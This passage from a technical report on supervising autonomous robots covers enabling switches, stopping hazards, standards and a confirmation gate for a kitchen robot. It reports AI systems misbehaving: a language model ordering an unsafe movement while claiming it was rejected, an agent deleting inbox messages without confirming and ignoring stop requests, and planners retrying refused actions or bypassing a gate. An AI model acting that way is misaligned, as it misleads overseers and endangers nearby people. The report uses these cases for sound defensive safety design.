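Other recent studies suggest that people look for signs that a robot is making little progress. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training and tended to intervene when progress stalled. Novices in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) also relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping. One participant with intermediate experience gave a robot stuck against a wall 10 to 20 seconds to free itself. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask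 For Help* (2026), people looked for a robot that stood still, slowed down or went back over areas it had already explored.

These are sensible signs that a robot needs help, but a robot moving a pot smoothly towards somebody's head shows none of them. The studies were about completing tasks, so they do not show that people would miss such a movement. However, they suggest that supervising robots that often get stuck is poor preparation for spotting one that is about to hurt somebody.

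*Q-OIL* also gives a reason to prefer a control that only stops the robot. By the researchers' measure, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. Someone holding an enabling switch must notice that something is wrong but need not know a better movement.

#### Slower motion and a smaller workspace

At 125 millimetres per second, the pot in the earlier example takes 4.0 seconds to reach the colleague. If the movement looks normal over the same distance as before, the warning time is 2.0 seconds, which is enough even for the slower cook. But the job takes longer, and the earlier experiments suggest that people stand closer to a slow robot and take longer to notice its errors.

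Restricting the workspace can make prediction unnecessary. If the safety controller keeps the pot at least a metre from everyone, the cook does not have to guess which turn is wrong. This does not work when the robot has to hand something to a person, because it must then come within reach.

### Supervising from another room

Suppose the canteen moves the enabling switch to a control room, where a supervisor watches the kitchen through cameras. The robot cannot hurt the supervisor there. The three-position switch relies partly on a frightened person letting go or clenching, and a supervisor who is not in danger may do neither.

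There is little evidence on how remote supervisors react. Participants in the Nagaoka experiment did react to an on-screen collision, but they were expecting something to happen. A designer should assume that a remote supervisor has to decide to stop the robot and use the longer reaction times in the calculation.

The supervisor may also miss a shout or the sound of a pot boiling over, and sees the video after a delay. Local sensors can stop the robot without waiting for the supervisor. A person in the kitchen with a second enabling switch can also do this, but then the canteen saves no labour.

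European rules for autonomous mobile machinery give a distant person a different role. According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary from CEMA, the European farm-machinery association, a machine can have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a supervisor. The supervisor can stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. Physical borders or obstacle detection must keep the machine's travel safe within a defined working area.

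The local measures protect people nearby, so this arrangement relies on the machine detecting that something is wrong rather than on the supervisor's reflexes. A held control in the control room would still show that the supervisor had not left or collapsed. With an alert system, nobody would know this until an alert went unanswered.

### Hazards that remain after the robot stops

When the cook lets go, the arm stops, but whatever it is carrying or gripping may still be dangerous.

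#### Loads that fall or swing

If the gripper needs power to stay closed and the stop cuts that power, the pot falls. From a height of one metre, it hits the floor in 0.45 seconds, which gives people almost no time to step back. A gripper that a spring keeps closed would still hold the pot. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, in its rules on isolating energy sources, allows certain circuits to stay connected to hold parts, provided that special steps protect the operator.

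A load hanging from a hook or strap keeps moving after the arm has stopped. If the arm stops almost instantly from speed v, the load swings forward by roughly

x = v × √(L/g)

where L is the length of the strap and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a one-metre strap, the load swings about 8 centimetres beyond the stopping point at 250 millimetres per second and nearly half a metre at 1.5 metres per second. The designer has to add this distance to the arm's stopping distance.

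#### Hot liquids

Stopping suddenly can also throw soup out of the pot. During a steady deceleration a, the surface of the liquid settles at an angle θ given by

tan θ = a/g

At the 5 metres per second squared assumed earlier, the soup's surface tilts by about 27 degrees. In a pot 30 centimetres wide, the soup would rise almost 8 centimetres at the front edge. At 1 metre per second squared, it would rise about 1.5 centimetres. Real sloshing can be higher or lower, so the test with cold water is necessary.

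A gentler stop from 1.5 metres per second takes 1.13 metres instead of 0.23. From 250 millimetres per second, it takes only 3 centimetres, so a slow robot can stop both gently and quickly.

Low speed doesn't help once the robot has started to pour. If the cook lets go of the control then, the arm freezes with the pot tilted and the soup keeps running out. Turning the pot upright before stopping would be better, but that requires power and a working controller after the cook has let go, and the movement could hit somebody. The designer has to show that this last movement is as dependable as an ordinary stop.

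#### A person in the robot's grip

If the operator of a care robot releases the control while the robot is lifting a patient, the arm may lock and leave the patient hanging, or go limp and drop them. A kitchen robot's arm might trap someone's wrist against the counter, possibly that of the cook holding the control. Stopping the arm prevents it from pushing further, but the brakes may keep the wrist trapped.

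Force limits reduce the injury, and a manual brake release lets people free a trapped wrist. The Machinery Regulation requires a manufacturer's instructions to cover the immediate and gentle rescue of people. Someone who knows how to carry out the rescue still has to be there, and releasing the brakes can make the arm or its load drop.

### Two-legged robots

A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so stopping is not a safe default. If a broken wire in the enabling switch cuts power to the motors, the robot falls. A robot 1.6 metres tall can hit anyone within about that distance, or further away if it is walking or has its arms outstretched.

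In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to bring a humanoid robot to a standing stop. One estimator predicts whether the stop will succeed, and another assesses whether the robot can come to rest before it falls. The robot attempts to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable for the last five readings. Otherwise it goes into a damped mode, in which the joints resist movement as it falls.

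The stopping controller succeeded in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 simulated stops, which started from postures in recordings of human movement. It succeeded more than 94 per cent of the time below 2 metres per second but did worse at higher speeds. In a separate test, the estimators wrongly approved 31 of 797 stops that would fail and rejected 1,491 of 15,364 that would have succeeded. With those settings, a robot that could have stopped upright would instead fall about one time in ten.

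The researchers also tried 30 stops in each of five motions on a real robot. The hardest motion led to 28 failures, and the other four led to three, one, one and one. The researchers inferred these failures from the estimators' readings because they had not recorded the robot's posture. The result for the hardest motion does not mean that humanoids usually fall when stopped, but six failures in 120 attempts during the easier motions is still far too many for a safety function.

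The estimators use measurements of the robot's own body and have no map of its surroundings, so the robot may choose to fall without detecting a person standing beside it. Slow walking and a clear area larger than the robot's height reduce the danger. A robot that has to work within reach of people could first kneel or lean on a fixed support, but it may still have to stop mid-step on the way there.

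#### The state of ISO 25785-1

IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable when standing still. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, existing standards leave a gap in industrial workplaces because ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots does not apply to industry.

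The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning committee consultation had begun, so manufacturers cannot yet rely on it as a published standard.

An official of the American automation association A3 said the standard would be published around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (February 2026). *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would end in July 2028. DIN lists a project to adopt the standard in Europe, which began in January 2026.

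The draft excludes homes and other non-industrial settings, robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, and hazards from loads such as molten metal and acids. It doesn't list hot soup as an example, so the designer of a two-legged kitchen robot would have to check whether the exclusion covers it. A planned second part will cover integrating these robots into complete applications.

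Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports on a Chinese draft plan for at least 100 standards by 2028, covering safety and other subjects. Public comment on the draft closed on 23 September.

### Watching more than one robot

Suppose a supervisor looks at each of n robots in turn for g seconds and needs s seconds to switch to the next one and understand what it is doing. With two or more robots, the share of time available for each is

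f = g / [n × (g + s)]

and each goes unwatched for n × (g + s) − g seconds at a time.

Suppose also that a danger gives 3 seconds' warning and that the supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to stop the robot. The supervisor then has to be watching that robot at some point during the first 1.5 seconds. If the danger begins at a random moment, the chance of this is

P = (g + 1.5) / [n × (g + s)]

With g = 4 seconds and s = 1 second, the results are:

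| Robots | Share of time for each | Time unwatched | Arm travel in that time at 250 mm/s | Chance of a timely stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 s | 0 m | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 6 s | 1.5 m | 55% |
| 4 | 20% | 16 s | 4 m | 28% |
| 8 | 10% | 36 s | 9 m | 14% |

The times are illustrative, and the last column is optimistic because it assumes the supervisor recognises every danger on sight. Adding a second robot nearly halves the chance of a timely stop. A longer warning raises that chance, so slower robots are easier to supervise in groups.

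Holding several switches is also awkward. A person can hold one in each hand, but eight robots would need a shared switch, and releasing it would stop them all. If each robot needs to be stopped once an hour, the whole group stops eight times an hour. This gives the supervisor a reason to hesitate before releasing the switch, or to tape it down.

#### Robots that ask for attention

The supervisor could wait for robots to ask for help instead of checking each one in turn. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* tested this with people who supervised a robot while sorting objects into categories as a side task. They found it hard to divide their attention. A learned system of alerts lowered their reported workload compared with no alerts or with alerts at a fixed threshold. However, the study did not test one person supervising several robots.

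In *REALM* (2025), the robot generated 50 possible continuations of its movement to estimate whether it needed help, and signalled the result with coloured lights. People needed significantly less time and input with this method. The alerts do not solve the problem of a robot that is mistakenly confident, but the paper suggests that future versions may let people take over in that case.

That case could account for most of the remaining danger. Suppose eight robots give an alert for nine dangers in ten, and the supervisor always responds in time. The supervisor also stops 14 per cent of the dangers without an alert by looking from robot to robot. The alerts and the supervisor's watching together prevent about 91 harmful events in 100, but the watching prevents little more than one of these. A robot that can detect that it needs help could stop by itself and wait, which would also work when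 two robots need help at once.

### Rules for robots with learned behaviour

#### ISO 10218:2025

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers learned policies only indirectly. A reader's comment on The Robot Report quotes the standard's definition of an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes. This definition applies whether a person wrote the program or a model learned it. An industrial arm with a learned policy therefore needs the same enabling function, speed limits and stopping functions as any other.

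The foreword to Part 1 does not list learned behaviour among the main changes. A manufacturer who follows the standard can limit what a policy can do, but should not expect it to provide a method for testing whether the policy chooses sensible movements.

#### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as a 2026 Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms. This summer's amendments did not change that date.

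According to the European Parliament's summary, the regulation requires a third party to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a guide by the law firm Gowling WLG, says that the same applies to machinery with such systems built in, and that machinery with self-evolving behaviour must stay within defined limits however its behaviour develops. CEMA notes that the risk assessment must account for the machine's later behaviour.

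These rules affect how a designer might make up for the limits of a held control. In the canteen, a conventional enabling switch and safety controller do not use machine learning. If they provide all the safety functions, the learned policy that moves the pot probably would not trigger third-party assessment by itself. A camera system that uses machine learning to detect people and stop the arm would probably trigger it, although the system may protect the colleague at the oven better than the cook can.

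Intertek points out that the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour" technically, so it is unclear exactly which systems count. It also warns that the term is interpreted more broadly than many technologists might assume. A manufacturer should therefore not assume that a robot is exempt because its policy stops learning before delivery.

#### The changes of July 2026

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission has to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

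The amending regulation also clarifies that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant only for automation or convenience. A control policy for a robot that carries soup could therefore injure somebody without counting as a safety component, so the designer has to control that risk under the general machinery rules.

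Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the change leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards, such as data governance rules, for up to two years. In the meantime, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, but the article argues that standards cannot replace legal duties.

The criticism is partly right, because the Machinery Regulation does not yet contain the AI Act's detailed duties. But the Regulation's own rules on self-evolving behaviour will apply from January 2027, and the AI Act's duties for AI in other regulated products also do not start until 2 August 2028. The greater uncertainty for machinery is that the Commission still has to adopt the requirements, so a manufacturer designing a robot now cannot read their final wording.

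## Designing and testing a confirmation gate for an autonomous robot

A designer who wants a person to confirm an autonomous robot's next action must make six decisions in this order: which step is hazardous, what kind of input confirms it, what limits the permission has, how the robot stops, where the gate sits in the control system, and how to test it. An invented example illustrates each decision.

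In a large restaurant kitchen, a wheeled robot with one arm carries open pans of hot oil from a row of fryers to a filter table. A language model plans the order of the jobs, and a learned policy moves the wheels and the arm. Each pan takes 6 seconds to pass a cook, travelling 1.5 metres at 250 millimetres per second. The robot makes 30 of these passes an hour. A waiter who walks in through a nearby swing door at 1.6 metres per second crosses the pan's route 3 seconds later.

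### Naming the hazardous step

"Handling oil" is too broad a category for a gate because it covers hours of mostly harmless work. The step that can burn the cook is moving the pan from the fryer to the filter table. The robot should ask for confirmation just before this step, while the pan still rests on the fryer and the robot can wait as long as necessary. If it waited for confirmation halfway through, the cook would have to decide with a pan of hot oil hanging beside them.

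The designer should first try to get rid of the step. Cooler oil, a latched lid or a route behind a screen would protect the cook and the waiter better than any button. But suppose the kitchen has to filter the oil hot and the pans have no lids.

### Choosing the input

One-time approval suits an action that ends before anybody could react, such as dropping a basket of chips into the fryer, or one that is more dangerous if stopped halfway, such as pouring. Held confirmation suits a movement that lasts several seconds, that somebody can watch, and that becomes safer when it stops. Requiring input from two people makes sense when both are exposed to the hazard, or when neither can see the whole route.

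The pan's pass lasts long enough for the cook to react, and stopping it usually helps, which favours held confirmation. One-time approval would be less tiring, but the cook would press the button 240 times in an eight-hour shift and might not give the later presses much attention.

#### How people answer permission prompts

Recent data on confirmation prompts come from Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless.

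The same post describes a more informative experiment, in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in manual review looking poor. The automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them.

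Users were more careful in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Thirty-four people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions in a simulated day, all described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, and people approved those 40.3 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 88 per cent for a phone call to the airport to 21 per cent for a public post saying that the user was travelling. People averaged about 8 seconds per action.

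The two experiments measured different things, since an unrequested phone call is not dangerous in the way a destructive command is. Still, Yan's results suggest that people refuse more often when they understand the consequence and dislike it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports involving agents and users' files, also suggests this. It finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

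Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to make them careful. In another of Yan's groups, people first set standing rules and then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions that reached them. The groups are not strictly comparable, because each person's rules determined which prompts that person saw, and Yan did not randomly assign some late recruits to this group.

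#### From software prompts to hot oil

The cook has some advantages over a programmer. The hazard is visible and close to the cook's own body, the cook doesn't have to decipher code, and the passes come two minutes apart. But nearly all the passes will be safe, and the cook makes the same movement to press every time.

People can still act out of habit when the hazard is physical. In Trump and Etherton's foot-switch experiment, the operators could see the obstruction but still pressed too early about a third of the time. They worked much faster than the cook does, so their error rate, like the testers' 13.6 per cent, does not apply to the cook. The designer can measure the cook's own rate by filling the pan with cold water, occasionally leaving a box on the route, and counting how often the cook presses anyway.

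Held confirmation has the same weakness at the start, because a cook can start holding the switch as automatically as they would tap a button. Its advantage is that the cook can still notice the box and let go during the next 6 seconds.

The robot should not start skipping the gate because the user has approved many actions in a row. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. They also recommend letting users show whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. In the kitchen, the user could have one button for "not now" and another for "use a different route".

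### Limiting what the input permits

A press that meant "carry on" would let the robot do anything the planner proposed next. The cook's press should permit one pass, within limits that the safety controller can check:

| Limit | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Action | One pass from the fryer to the filter table |
| Route | The planned line, with 5 cm of tolerance on each side |
| Speed | No more than 250 mm/s |
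| Pan | Level to within 2 degrees |
| Start | Within half a second of the press |
| End | On arrival, on release, or after 7 seconds at the latest |
| Excluded | Pouring, a second attempt, any other route |

The 7 seconds allow for a gentle start and stop as well as the pass itself.

Some recent robots driven by language models act in short steps. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), software checks whether the robot arm can make each movement that a model proposes, runs the movement for a limited time, and then gives the model a new observation. This keeps the robot from acting for long on old information, but a movement that the arm can make may still be dangerous.

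#### How long a permission stays valid

The Japanese interlock model described earlier has a rule for the expiry. Umezaki (梅崎) and colleagues assign every safety signal an effective life L:

L ≤ t′_H − τ − (Δt_C + Δt_B)

Here τ is when the check begins, and t′_H is a moment just before harm could first occur. Δt_C is the time the check takes, and Δt_B is the time needed to avoid the harm. The signal can start only when the check is complete, and it must end while there is still time to stop.

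Suppose the cook takes 1.0 second to look along the route and at the door. In the worst case, the waiter comes in just after the cook starts looking and reaches the route 3.0 seconds later. The robot needs 0.35 seconds to stop, made up of 0.1 seconds for the controller and 0.25 seconds for gentle braking. The cook's look therefore supports a permission of at most

L = 3.0 − 1.0 − 0.35 = 1.65 seconds

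The pass takes 6 seconds, so a single look would be enough only if the door were about 12 metres from the route. A sensor that cancels the permission when the door opens is more practical, because it prevents the waiter from arriving unnoticed. The system still needs a similar check for people already in the kitchen, for example with a safety-rated laser scanner.

Holding the switch does not count as a new check, because the cook may be looking elsewhere. The slow reaction time from the pendant experiment was 1.42 seconds. Without the door sensor, a cook who reacted that slowly could look away for no more than about 1.2 seconds at a time.

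#### An approval given before the scene changes

The planner should finish working out the route before the gate signals that the robot is ready. If the cook gave approval before the planner had finished, the permission would often expire before the robot moved. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, measured median response times of 3.7 to 5.9 seconds for three commercial language models that chose a humanoid robot's actions. The safety controller stores the planned route when the gate gives the ready signal, and any new plan needs a new press.

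The same applies if the pan, the robot's base or the people move. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a remotely controlled humanoid that stands in a slightly different place each time it approaches a panel. Its software uses the head camera to recalculate the robot's motion limits at every visit, because the neighbouring switches have moved relative to the arm. An approval for "the usual route" is unreliable for the same reason if the robot has parked 20 centimetres further from the fryer.

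Umezaki and colleagues stress that a safety system must erase its signal as dependably as it creates it. A wireless pendant constantly renews its signal, but a stored note that the cook has approved stays in memory until a program deletes it. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models that Bajrami and colleagues tested, acted on stale information when it kept refusing commands for up to eight turns because of a camera fault that had already ended. Refusing was the safe error in that case, but an outdated approval would let the robot keep moving the pan.

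### Defining the stop

When the cook lets go, the robot should slow at about 1 metre per second squared. Including the controller delay, the pan stops after 0.35 seconds and about 6 centimetres of travel. The arm keeps the pan level, and a spring keeps the gripper closed even without power. Once everything is still, the safety controller removes power from the motors, and brakes hold the wheels and joints.

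Umezaki had worked on a similar combination thirty years earlier. In *System Applications*, Umezaki, Ikeda and colleagues (1990) describe a carriage they built, which a worker rides for jobs high up in automated plants. It moves only while a touch sensor on the control bar confirms that the rider is there and wants to move, and only if other sensors confirm its position and speed and that the way is clear of people. Its normal speed limit is 15 metres per minute (250 millimetres per second), the same as the pan's.

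The carriage also starts and stops gradually, so the rider does not fall and the load does not shift. If it fails to slow down, a separate fail-safe circuit stops it abruptly. Judging by the force on the bar in a test with the gentle stop disabled, a rider could still keep their balance. The kitchen robot needs the same backup, but oil spills more easily than a rider holding a bar falls, so the designer has to test the abrupt stop with cold water and mark the pan's fill line at a level that does not spill.

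The stop should not depend on the learned policy that carries the pan. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) trains a humanoid's routines for aborting and falling separately from its acrobatic task, so a new task policy means retraining only the part that predicts whether the task will succeed. If the kitchen robot uses a fixed braking routine, updating the policy does not change the stop itself. The designer still has to repeat the tests if the update changes how the robot holds the pan.

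#### Restarting after a release

After a stop, the pan is still hot and may be hanging beside the cook. The cook has to let go of the switch completely, choose "continue" or "back to the fryer", and press again. Either movement counts as a new pass with its own limits. The robot must not resume by itself once the waiter has gone.

Releasing an enabling switch stops all motion, but on some research robots, letting go of the control restarts autonomous motion. In *I3L* (2026), a person takes control from the learned policy by touching or moving a hand controller. When the person lets go, the policy makes a new plan and the robot continues on its own. One version of the robot holds still while it waits for the new plan instead of finishing an obsolete one, which is a good rule for the kitchen too. A worker who uses both kinds of device could confuse them and make a dangerous mistake, so the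 devices should look and feel different.

### Placing the gate in the safety controller

The planner may request a pass, but it must not be able to create the permission or make it last longer. The signals therefore run in this order:

1. The planner sends the complete route to the safety controller and requests a pass.
2. The controller checks the route against the limits, confirms that the door is closed and the area is clear, and lights a lamp beside the switch.
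3. The cook presses the switch, whose two contacts connect directly to the controller.
4. The controller enables the motors and starts its own timer.
5. The learned policy moves the pan while the controller checks the speed, the route and the tilt.

In the notation used earlier, the pan may move while

W = I AND H AND B AND Z AND (t − t₀ ≤ 7 s)

The robot's software supplies only I, the command to move. The cook presses the switch at t₀, and H is 1 while the cook holds it in its middle position. B is 1 while the movement stays within its limits, and Z is 1 while the door is closed and the area is clear. If any condition fails, the controller must also keep W at 0 until the cook releases the switch and presses it again. Otherwise the pan would start moving as soon as an open door closed.

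#### Why an instruction to the model is not enough

The planner may not follow an instruction never to move the pan without the cook's permission, although writing one would be much easier than building a gate. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Bajrami and colleagues tested such instructions for robots by giving four language models written safety rules, such as moving at no more than 30 per cent of full speed when a person was within a metre. In tests that used scripted text in place of the robot and its sensors, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together broke the rules six times in 2,000 commands, while GPT-4o-mini broke them 55 times in 1,000. A preliminary repeat with a simulated robot produced the same ranking. In one of the text tests, GPT-4o-mini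 ordered a movement at 50 per cent speed when a person was 0.6 metres away, although its written reply described the command as rejected. The lamp beside the cook's switch should therefore depend on the safety controller and never on text from the model.

These models are small, and stronger ones may well follow the rules better, but testing could hardly show that they are good enough. A model that made no mistakes in 1,000 commands could still have a true error rate as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit). At 30 passes an hour, that would mean one error about every 11 hours. A safety function at performance level d must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

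The models are also too slow. At the response times Bajrami and colleagues measured, the pan would travel 0.9 to 1.5 metres, most or all of the pass, before the model produced an output. They conclude that fixed monitors on the robot should enforce rules with a clear threshold.

A language model can still help write the rules. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) uses one to turn safety requirements into formal rules, which duplicated hardware then enforces without the model.

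#### A separate program is only part of the answer

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate software layer that checks an agent's actions, monitors them and lets a person intervene. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. Simpler filters that checked an action only before it began intercepted unauthorised actions equally well, but they detected none of the violations that arose later, while the proposed layer detected 61.3 per cent of them.

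This supports checking throughout the pass, because a check at the start cannot detect a waiter who arrives in the third second. When conditions changed during an action, the simulated robot still continued unsafely in 22.2 per cent of cases, which shows how far ordinary software is from a safety function.

#### Ways around the gate

A planner may keep requesting a pass after the gate has refused it. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), the language model GPT-6 Astra chose target positions for a robot's gripper. When the software rejected a target, the robot stayed still and the model tried again from the same observation. In the kitchen, repeated requests could make the lamp flash every few seconds until the cook pressed the switch just to stop the flashing. After a refusal, the controller should ignore further requests for the same pass until the cook resets it.

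A robot with an arm could confirm its own actions by pressing the switch, either as part of a plan or by bumping into it. The switch therefore needs to be outside the area that the safety controller allows the arm to enter.

The designer can check the placement by replacing the planner with a laptop and sending the safety controller every message the connection accepts, including false claims that the cook has agreed. The motors must stay off unless somebody presses the switch. While somebody holds it, no message may extend the 7 seconds or change the route.

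### The same pass under three designs

Suppose for now that there is no door sensor, and that the waiter opens the door 2 seconds after the pass begins, when the front edge of the pan has moved 0.5 metres. The waiter will cross the route at the 1.25-metre mark, and both will arrive there at 5 seconds.

With one-time approval, the cook's press has no further effect and the pan keeps moving. The cook can only shout or reach for an emergency stop. The waiter may see the pan in time, but the design does not ensure it.

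With held confirmation, if a cook who is watching the door lets go within 1.42 seconds, the pan stops at least 0.34 metres short of the waiter's path. If the cook doesn't look up until 4 seconds, an average reaction of 0.53 seconds stops the pan 0.06 metres short, but a slow reaction would not stop it in time.

In the third design, a dishwasher at the sink also holds an enabling switch, and the pan moves only while both people hold their switches. If the dishwasher can see the door, the pan stops in time even though the cook is looking down. The second switch adds little if both people are watching the pan.

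| | One-time approval | Held confirmation | Two people holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input per hour | 30 presses | 30 presses, 3 minutes of holding | 3 minutes of holding for each person |
| Cook sees the waiter at once | Pan continues | Stops 0.34 m short or better | Stops 0.34 m short or better |
| Cook looks up at 4 seconds | Pan continues | 6 cm short with an average reaction, too late with a slow one | Depends on the dishwasher |
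| Cook's free hand reaches over the route | Pan continues | Stops only if the cook lets go | Stops if either person lets go |
| Unwanted stops, if each holder slips in 2% of passes | None | 0.6 an hour | 1.2 an hour |

Three minutes an hour is a modest burden, about 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Requiring a second person adds more than another three minutes. If the dishwasher takes an average of 20 seconds to put down a tray and reach the switch, the robot waits 10 minutes every hour. That delay would soon tempt somebody to tape the second switch down.

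A door sensor does better than any of these inputs because it stops the pan at 2.35 seconds, almost 0.7 metres short of the waiter's path, even if nobody is looking. For this kitchen, the sensible choice is held confirmation by the cook, with sensors for the door and the surrounding area. A second switch is worth adding only if the dishwasher regularly works within reach of a splash. One-time approval with the same sensors would also protect the waiter, but the cook would have no quick way to stop a pan that came too close.

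### Testing the gate

The designer should run the tests in the real kitchen, with cold water in the pan up to the fill line and, at first, a dummy in the cook's place. The designer should repeat each test near the start of the route, beside the cook and near the table, and use the longest stopping distance, not the average. Repeated tests can reveal a bad design but cannot prove a very low failure rate. Even 60 faultless trials are compatible with a true failure rate of 5 per cent, so the designer has to determine the performance level by analysing the circuits.

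The last test in the list, for the wrong person, needs some preparation because an enabling switch does not identify its holder. A short cable keeps the switch at the cook's worktop, where the holder can see the route. A pressure mat confirms that somebody is standing there, and a key can limit use to trained staff. The scanner has to detect anyone else who has no switch and could be splashed.

In the table, a "clean stop" means that the pan stops within 6 centimetres and within 0.35 seconds of the contacts opening. It also means that the pan stays level and in the gripper, nothing spills, and the robot stays still until somebody has let go completely, chosen a movement and pressed again.

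| Test | What the tester does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Lets go of the switch during a pass | Clean stop |
| Squeeze | Squeezes hard, then relaxes slowly through the middle position | Clean stop, with no movement while the hand relaxes |
| Dropped device | Drops the switch onto the floor during a pass, from working height and at several angles | Clean stop, and no permission from a damaged switch |
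| Lost signal | Unplugs the cable or, on a wireless version, blocks and delays the radio messages | Clean stop, with at most 0.1 seconds extra for a wireless link, and no restart when the signal returns |
| Taped switch | Tapes the switch in the middle position during a pass | The pass ends within 7 seconds, and no other pass starts until the controller has registered a full release |
| Changed scene | Opens the door, steps into the area, moves the pan or sends a new route, both before and after the press | No start, or a clean stop if the pan is already moving, and the old press never permits the new situation |
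| Wrong person | Presses with nobody on the mat, presses without the key, and presses while a colleague without a switch stands within reach of a splash | The pan does not move in any of the three cases |
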